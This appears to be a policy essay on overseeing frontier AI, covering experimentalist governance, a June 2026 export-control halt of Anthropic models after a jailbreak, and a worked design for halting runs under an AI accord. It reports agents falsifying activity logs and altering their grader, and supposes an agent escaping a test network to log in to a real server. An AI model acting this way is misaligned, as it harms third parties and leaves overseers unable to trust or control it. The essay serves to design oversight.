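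The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972, normally had to invite outsiders, including manufacturers, to develop safety standards before it could write its own. It issued few standards in its early years. Congress abolished the procedure in 1981, but told the Commission to rely on voluntary industry standards where these were adequate. Moe sees such structures partly as concessions to business.

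His theory is hard to test because a sincere defender of fair procedure may ask for the same clause as a company that wants to cripple the agency. One useful test is to look at what happens while the procedure runs. A rule that a stop order needs a judge's approval, with a decision due within three days, protects a developer from an arbitrary halt. Without the deadline, a developer could keep a dangerous model running for months by prolonging the case. Founders should ask the supporters of each safeguard whether they would accept a time limit on it.

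### Provisional goals and comparison

Neither theory helps much when founders don't yet know what a good rule would be. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe a method for this, called experimentalist governance, in *Learning from Difference* (2008). A central body and the organisations it oversees agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress. Each organisation chooses its own methods, reports its results and explains them to its peers. The participants then revise the goals and measures based on what they learn.

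An overseer could start by setting AI developers the goal of discovering 80% of their agents' unauthorised actions within a day. It would secretly stage such actions at each developer and count how many the developer noticed. If one developer noticed 95% and two others only 60%, those two would have to adopt the first developer's method or show that another works as well. The next year's goal could be 90%. The overseer would learn what is possible without designing a monitoring system itself.

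Sabel and Zeitlin's European examples include the Water Framework Directive of 2000, which set a goal of "good" status for rivers, lakes and coastal waters by 2015. National authorities chose their own measures, compared their methods and revised their plans every six years. They now have much more comparable data, but regular comparison did not ensure that governments met the goal. The European Environment Agency found that only 37% of surface waters had good ecological status in 2021, although one poor indicator can lower a water body's whole rating, and the waters might be worse without the directive.

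Participants also need a reason to report honestly. Sabel and Zeitlin see value in a "penalty default", an outcome so unattractive that participants prefer to cooperate. The Commission's power to impose its own rules if the Code of Practice failed worked roughly this way. But no penalty makes it acceptable to learn from an irreversible disaster, so an overseer would still need a few fixed limits and should use provisional goals only where mistakes are small enough to correct.

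### Approving changes in advance

Developers change their models after release, and an overseer with a small staff can't review every update. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer of medical devices that use AI include a Predetermined Change Control Plan in its application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

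The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, and Novelli and colleagues recommend wider use of such plans. They could save an AI overseer a lot of review time. Suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year and each takes two weeks to review, for a total of 100 weeks. If 45 of them fit a plan that takes six weeks to review, the total falls to 16 weeks, with six for the plan and ten for the other five updates.

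Small approved changes can add up, though. If a plan lets each update increase the number of dangerous answers by up to 10%, ten updates could multiply that number by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The developer should therefore have to compare each version with both the previous one and the one the overseer first approved.

Novelli and colleagues point out that plans also cover only changes that someone foresaw. A medical device that reads X-rays has a narrow task, and Rost notes that the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI. But a frontier model may gain an ability its developer didn't plan for. A plan for such a model could permit new languages and stronger filters, but it should lapse if tests reveal a dangerous new ability or the developer gives the model's agents more access to other systems.

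### Publication, then contract, then statute

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose building oversight in three steps. First, a developer publishes who can stop a model and who can override that person, along with a record of its major decisions. Competitors learn how the company makes decisions but little about what its models can do, so one developer can start alone. Next, a contract gives someone outside the company the power to stop specified actions. Finally, a statute binds developers that never signed and those that would otherwise withdraw or move their work abroad when a stop became expensive.

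The paper lists 50 older safeguards, from the football referee to the product recall, and finds that almost all began as one rule at one point. The list can't show how often a first step leads to a second, because it includes safeguards that people still remember but omits voluntary schemes that went no further than an announcement. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

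The first step could also reduce the pressure to take the next one. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect every developer to express support, most to publish something that nobody can check, and markets to conclude that the problem is under control. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) warn of a related danger, "legitimacy before protection", in which governments win the public's trust by listing the AI systems they use before anyone affected has a right to challenge those systems.

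Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and analysed 49 documents from 19 American states. North Carolina already requires its agencies to keep track of their AI systems. Its rules also tell agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly create no enforceable right. The state has named officials and set dates in 2026 and 2027 for further protections, so these may still follow.

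Protections added to a policy later can be removed, as happened with federal policy on AI. Agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added protections, including rights to be notified and to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed those two rights but kept the lists.

Founders can lower this risk by naming the next step when they announce the first. Gaikwad and colleagues ask which later law, budget or contract will enforce each promise. For example, a voluntary scheme could expire after 18 months unless an outside body confirmed that developers had signed the contract the scheme was meant to prepare. Because developers might be glad to see the scheme end, its expiry would achieve little unless something they like less followed, as with the EU's Code of Practice.

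### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, the United States had no statute for halting a dangerous AI model, so the government used a law written for other purposes. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to make Fable find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

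On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the security concern.

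The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stopped more harmless requests than before.

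Speed is the best argument for the order. The government acted three days after the release, while Congress might have needed years to pass a law. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. According to his account, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak could have helped someone make a working cyberweapon. If he was right, a short halt while experts examined the evidence was reasonable.

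Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, halting Fable prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted to sell the product. The government could also have reasoned that one successful jailbreak raised the chance of a more serious one, but it published no evidence that would let outsiders judge this.

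The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while foreign engineers at Anthropic could not have worked on the repair. The halt became global only because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality.

The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein thinks the department could more easily control the model's weights, or perhaps particular dangerous answers. No court settled the question. A legal technology company sued on 23 June but dropped the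 case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Critics also suspected favouritism. The Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. None of this proves a political motive, but the department could have answered the suspicion if it had published its reasons and applied a common standard.

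At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the department had relied on its own assessment of the risk and that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the government had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary testing framework of June. The order had thus created an unofficial penalty for not following that framework. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

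The Cato Institute (2026), Rozenshtein and Anthropic all concluded that Congress should create a proper procedure. Anthropic's draft bill of October proposed one.

### Reasons, appeals and secrecy

Congress largely exempted export controls from the ordinary checks on federal agencies, including the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, described licensing decisions under an earlier export law as "final and unreviewable". The exemption is easier to defend for a shipment of missile parts, where delay or publicity could help an enemy, than for a product with millions of users.

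| Safeguard | The June order | What an AI statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No specific concern in the letter | Written reasons, with any secret part in an annex |
| Standard | None published | A stated level of added risk |
| Scope | All foreign users and staff | The narrowest order that removes the danger |
| Duration | No published end date | Expiry after 14 days unless an independent panel extends it |
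| Equal treatment | One developer | The same test for other models with the same ability |
| Review | Largely exempt from ordinary court review | A fast appeal, with the order in force meanwhile |

Appeals can be possible even when some of the evidence is secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. The ruling concerned property Ralls had already bought, so a developer that loses only permission to export might not get the same protection. A statute could explicitly grant that protection and let lawyers with security clearance examine the secret evidence.

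Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that classification should cover the content of a decision record but never its existence. The public would then know that an order had been made, who made it, and when the government had to reconsider the classification.

An appeal panel also makes mistakes. Suppose an overseer issues 20 stop orders, of which five are unjustified and cost $200 million each. A panel that cancels four of these five saves $800 million. If it also cancels 10% of the 15 justified orders, it loses 1.5 of them on average. If each justified order would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $200 million, a net benefit of $800 million, the panel's mistakes cost $1.2 billion, more than it saved. With an error rate of 5%, they would cost $600 million, and the appeals would be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out any orders that officials never issue because they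 expect a panel to cancel them, but it still suggests that the panel needs technical experts as well as judges.

European law combines several of these safeguards. Before fining a developer of a general-purpose model, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A lawsuit doesn't normally suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer usually has to comply while the case is pending.

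### Complaints about an overseer that does nothing

Appeals mostly protect developers from an overseer that does too much, while people who think it does too little have fewer options. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and an overseer that expects lawsuits only when it acts has a reason to wait.

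A right to complain can partly correct this. Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for any AI rule: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. The EU AI Act gives companies a better way to complain than it gives individuals. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. An ordinary user can complain to a national authority, but that authority does not supervise the models.

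An AI overseer could be required to answer every serious complaint within, say, 30 days, either by opening a case or by explaining in writing why it won't. Developers might flood it with complaints about competitors, so it would need permission to reject weak ones briefly. An outside inspector could then review a random sample of the rejections. The reviews of how Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse were supervised came too late to save either bank, but the reviewers could trace years of hesitation because they had access to the supervisors' files. The mandate should give the inspector the same access from the first day, including to cases where staff recommended action and their superiors declined.

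## A worked example: completing the White House accord

An inspector's access to files, a deadline and a right of appeal each take only a sentence or two to write into a mandate. The design below adds such provisions for two bodies in the White House Accord, the outside auditor and the company's board committee. It is an illustration that no company, official or evaluator has proposed, and its deadlines and sums of money are invented.

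The signatories have started to set some dates, which is an improvement because the Accord had none. At a meeting with officials on 3 December 2026, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The word "hire", however, suggests that each company will still choose and pay its own auditor, and a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who isn't allowed to read any of its logs.

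Two signatories already interpret the clause on outside auditors very differently. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR nearly as much access as an employee has. In November, OpenAI let four groups carry out much narrower assessments. thezvi reports that OpenAI presented these as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and finds the claim plausible. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the two cases support her warning.

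### Two options for each blank

| Blank | Rejected option | Chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Approved topics and a list of approved staff | Access like an employee's to code, logs and staff, as a contractual right |
| Appointment | The developer chooses its evaluator | An independent pool draws one at random from a qualified list, for two years |
| Pay | The developer pays its evaluator | The signatories pay equal shares into the pool |
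| Trigger | Evidence of an imminent catastrophe | A model logs in to an outside system, or runs a command on it, without the owner's permission |
| Deadline | The committee's next scheduled meeting | 48 hours after the evaluator first records the evidence |
| Default | The run continues until the committee acts | The run stays halted for up to 14 days |
| Sanction | One large agreed sum | A court order, plus $3 million for each day the developer ignores a halt |
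| Appeal | An ordinary lawsuit | A standing panel that rules within 72 hours, with the halt in force meanwhile |

The lead evaluator at a developer can halt a run for up to 72 hours without asking anyone. The board committee has 48 hours to confirm or lift the halt in writing. If it lifts the halt and the evaluator objects, the panel decides by hour 72, and the committee's decision stands if the panel misses that deadline. If the committee says nothing, the halt continues until day 14, and only the panel can extend it.

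**Access.** Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that the chosen option is realistic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest still need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI's outside investigators first received incomplete transcripts, which is a good reason to make access broad. The design also prevents a developer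 from ending access while a finding is open.

**Appointment and pay.** The Gujarat experiment supports both choices, but it tested them together with repeat checks, so the pool would also have a second team recheck a random share of each evaluator's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it and runs a joint business group with the firm. Under the design, Accenture could not evaluate Anthropic but might evaluate a developer with which it had no other business. A firm that had helped build a developer's controls could not assess them either.

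The list of qualified evaluators could start from California's new process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, so after excluding those with conflicts, the random draw might be between only two or three. Money is a smaller problem. Twenty evaluators for each of the six signatories, at $500,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $60 million a year in total, or $10 million per company.

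**Trigger.** American bank regulation supports an early trigger, because its capital trigger often came too late. An unauthorised login is also easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. The wording has to be narrow, or a developer will relabel the event, much as Silicon Valley Bank's failed liquidity tests became an "operational" shortfall. Unexplained traffic would not halt a run, but the evaluator and the developer would have to investigate it within 24 hours. Otherwise, signs like those OpenAI's engineers saw in May 2026 would again lead to no action.

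**Deadline and default.** Supervisors never delivered their enforcement agreement to Silicon Valley Bank, which is the best reason for a short deadline that runs from when the evidence appears rather than from when the assessment is finished. The default is modeled on the automatic growth limits for undercapitalized American banks, so a developer gains nothing by delaying. If a pause costs $10 million a week, as in the earlier example, 72 hours cost about $4.3 million. Under the stopping rule for pauses, that is worth paying if there is at least a 0.01% chance of a $50 billion harm that the pause would reveal and a longer halt would prevent.

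**Sanction.** If a halt costs a developer $10 million a week, ignoring it saves about $1.4 million a day, so a payment of $3 million a day makes each further day a loss. Credit Suisse delayed for years and the Swiss regulator could not make it pay for the delay, which supports a daily payment over a single sum. The money would go to the people and companies harmed, so that the overseer does not depend on penalties for income. Because an American court might not enforce the payment, the contract also lets the pool ask for an immediate court order.

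European practice under the AI Act supports keeping the halt in force during an appeal. The appeal panel would have two engineers and a former judge, none with ties to a signatory. The engineers are meant to reduce the risk that the panel cancels justified orders.

### An unauthorised login, hour by hour

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can break into computers. The test is meant to run on a simulated network, but one of the agents has found a way out.

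| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The lead evaluator sees in the network logs that an agent has logged in to a freight company's server with a password it found online. She records the time, which starts the committee's 48 hours. |
| Hour 1 | She orders a halt. The developer's duty engineer suspends the run and cuts network access for every agent in the same test environment. The developer's public services keep running. |
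| Hour 3 | The developer's security team copies the network logs, the agents' messages, the task instructions, the scoring program and the tested version of the model. The evaluator sends cryptographic fingerprints of the copies to the panel. |
| Hour 4 | The developer tells the freight company which account the agent used and when, so that it can change the password and check its own records. |
| Hour 6 | The committee's chair receives a two-page notice of what the evaluator knows, what she does not yet know and what the halt covers. The developer also files any incident report that state law requires. |
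| Hour 24 | The evaluator reports that three other agents tried the same password. She has found no sign that they copied data. |
| Hour 48 | The committee's members cannot agree and send no answer. The halt continues automatically. |
| Hour 50 | The developer appeals. It claims that the server was a decoy that a contractor had set up for the test. |
| Hour 110 | The panel rules that the server was real, because it is missing from the contractor's list of decoys and the freight company has confirmed the login. It upholds the halt but narrows it, so that other tests can resume offline. |
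| Day 9 | The developer has closed the gap in its network. The evaluator repeats the test, no agent gets out, and the halt ends. |

The engineer suspends the agents instead of deleting them because their messages and working memory may show why they left the simulated network. The evaluator relies on logs from the network equipment because agents can tamper with their own logs. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their activity logs and altered the program that graded them. The researchers therefore want the system that monitors an agent to keep the agent's log.

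The developer can contest the facts or the breadth of the order. Here it contests the facts and loses, but the panel lets its other tests resume. The nine days cost it about $13 million at the earlier rate.

The committee's silence does the public little harm in this case, but the design cannot make up for time lost before hour 0. If the agent had logged in three weeks before anyone read the log, the freight company would have been exposed for three weeks. OpenAI took far longer to understand the first signs than all the design's deadlines combined. With delays like that, better monitoring would help more than a faster committee.

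### The same login under the Accord as signed

The Accord, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, requires the outside evaluator to assess whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". If she saw the login, she would clearly have found a control that wasn't operating as intended. But she might never see it, because the text gives her no right to read network logs. If she did see it, she could tell the developer's internal team or save the finding for her next report.

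The Accord does not require anyone to preserve evidence. The developer could wipe the test environment the same evening, for security reasons that might be sincere, and destroy the best evidence of how the agent got out. The Accord also does not require the developer to warn the freight company, though state laws or contracts might.

The developer's managers would decide whether to restart the run. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but it has no deadline, so the run can continue while the committee says nothing. The December dates would help only slightly. If the login happened on 15 December and the committee first met on 31 January, it might not hear of the case until 47 days later.

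Nobody could give the developer an order, so it would not need an appeal. If it insisted that the server was a decoy, no outsider would settle the question, and it could hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year. Desai argues that an evaluator in such a dispute must be able to stand by the evidence, but this evaluator would risk her contract by doing so.

A conscientious developer might do everything in the first six hours of the timetable without being told to. Before the Accord existed, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure of its incident by searching roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and reporting the intrusions it found. The completed design would mostly add paperwork and an occasional unnecessary pause for such a developer, but it is more useful when a developer wants to finish the run first and investigate later.

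### A named person, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a company or government has answered the question of who can stop a model. A credible answer must meet four conditions. It must name the person responsible for the decision, rather than a committee or job title. It must give the date when the arrangement takes effect and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

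| Element | The Accord, with the December dates | The completed design |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Executives signed, but none is named as the owner of a decision to stop a model | Posts without names |
| Date | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Deadlines for each step, but no starting date |
| Number | None | Things to count, but no counts yet |
| Stop used or tested | None described, and no admission that there has been none | None, which the design can openly admit |

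The completed design therefore fails too. It would pass only once it had been signed, had a starting date, and the pool had begun to publish figures. The contract would have to name the lead evaluator at each developer, the chair of each board committee and the chair of the panel. The pool could then report how many halts each evaluator had ordered, how many the panel had cancelled, and how long the committees took to reply. Until someone used the power to halt a run, a yearly drill would test it.

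Naming the committee's chair exposes that person to blame, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose the decision that is easiest to defend. After a highly publicised intrusion, that would probably mean confirming every halt. They suggest that reviewers judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, whatever happened later.

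The test can reveal an empty promise, but a promise that passes may still describe a poor design. A developer could name a vice president who reports to the chief executive, give a date, publish the number of meetings held, and stop a minor service as a demonstration. It would then have supplied all four elements while still supervising itself.

### Withdrawal, misreading and outside rivals

The daily payment adds up to only about $1.1 billion in a year, and a halt might delay a release worth far more. A developer that expected to gain $2 billion by releasing first could ignore the halt and pay, unless a court stopped it. A developer could also leave the contract. The contract could require a year's notice and keep existing halts in force after a departure, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a developer can restructure or move its work to a country where the contract does not apply.

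Departures would also weaken the pool. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body in which no contributor provides more than 20% of the money. Six companies contributing equally would each provide 16.7%, within that limit. If one left, the other five would each pay exactly 20%, but if two left, the remaining four would have to pay 25% each or the pool would have to shrink. The same proposal suggests collecting two years of funding in advance, which would allow time to find other contributors. Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could also refuse to deal with a developer that had left, but they would need to agree to this before the dispute began.

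An evaluator could miss a real intrusion or mistake a harmless event for one. Suppose evaluators across all six companies examine 1,000 odd events a year, five of them real intrusions. If they recognise 95% of the intrusions and mistake 1% of the harmless events for intrusions, they will order about 15 halts a year, about ten of them by mistake. Ten mistaken 72-hour halts would cost $43 million in total, which is tolerable. If the committees stayed silent each time and the halts ran for 14 days, the cost would rise to $200 million, and the developers would have good reason to call the system reckless even though the evaluators were quite accurate.

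It is worse if the evaluator mistakes a real intrusion for a decoy, because then no deadline starts running. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with what it produces. He is drawing on experience from other security audits, not on data about METR. Even twenty evaluators would leave much unread, and a second team would catch the first team's errors only if it understood the evidence better.

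A rival outside the agreement could keep developing its models during a halt. The Accord's language covers every company that trains or deploys frontier models, but only six have signed. If the signatories account for 60% of the risk and the design halves the risk they create, total risk falls by 30%. If customers tired of halts move to outside developers, and the signatories' share of the risk drops to 30%, the design reduces total risk by only 15%. For models whose weights are already public, there may be no company for an evaluator to work inside.

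The signatories could try to close this gap by asking cloud providers to serve only companies that accept the same oversight. That would pressure a reckless rival, but also a careful start-up that could not afford $10 million a year. Crowell & Moring already consider the regular meetings an antitrust risk, and this arrangement would look much more like a cartel. A court might well strike it down unless Congress had authorised it.
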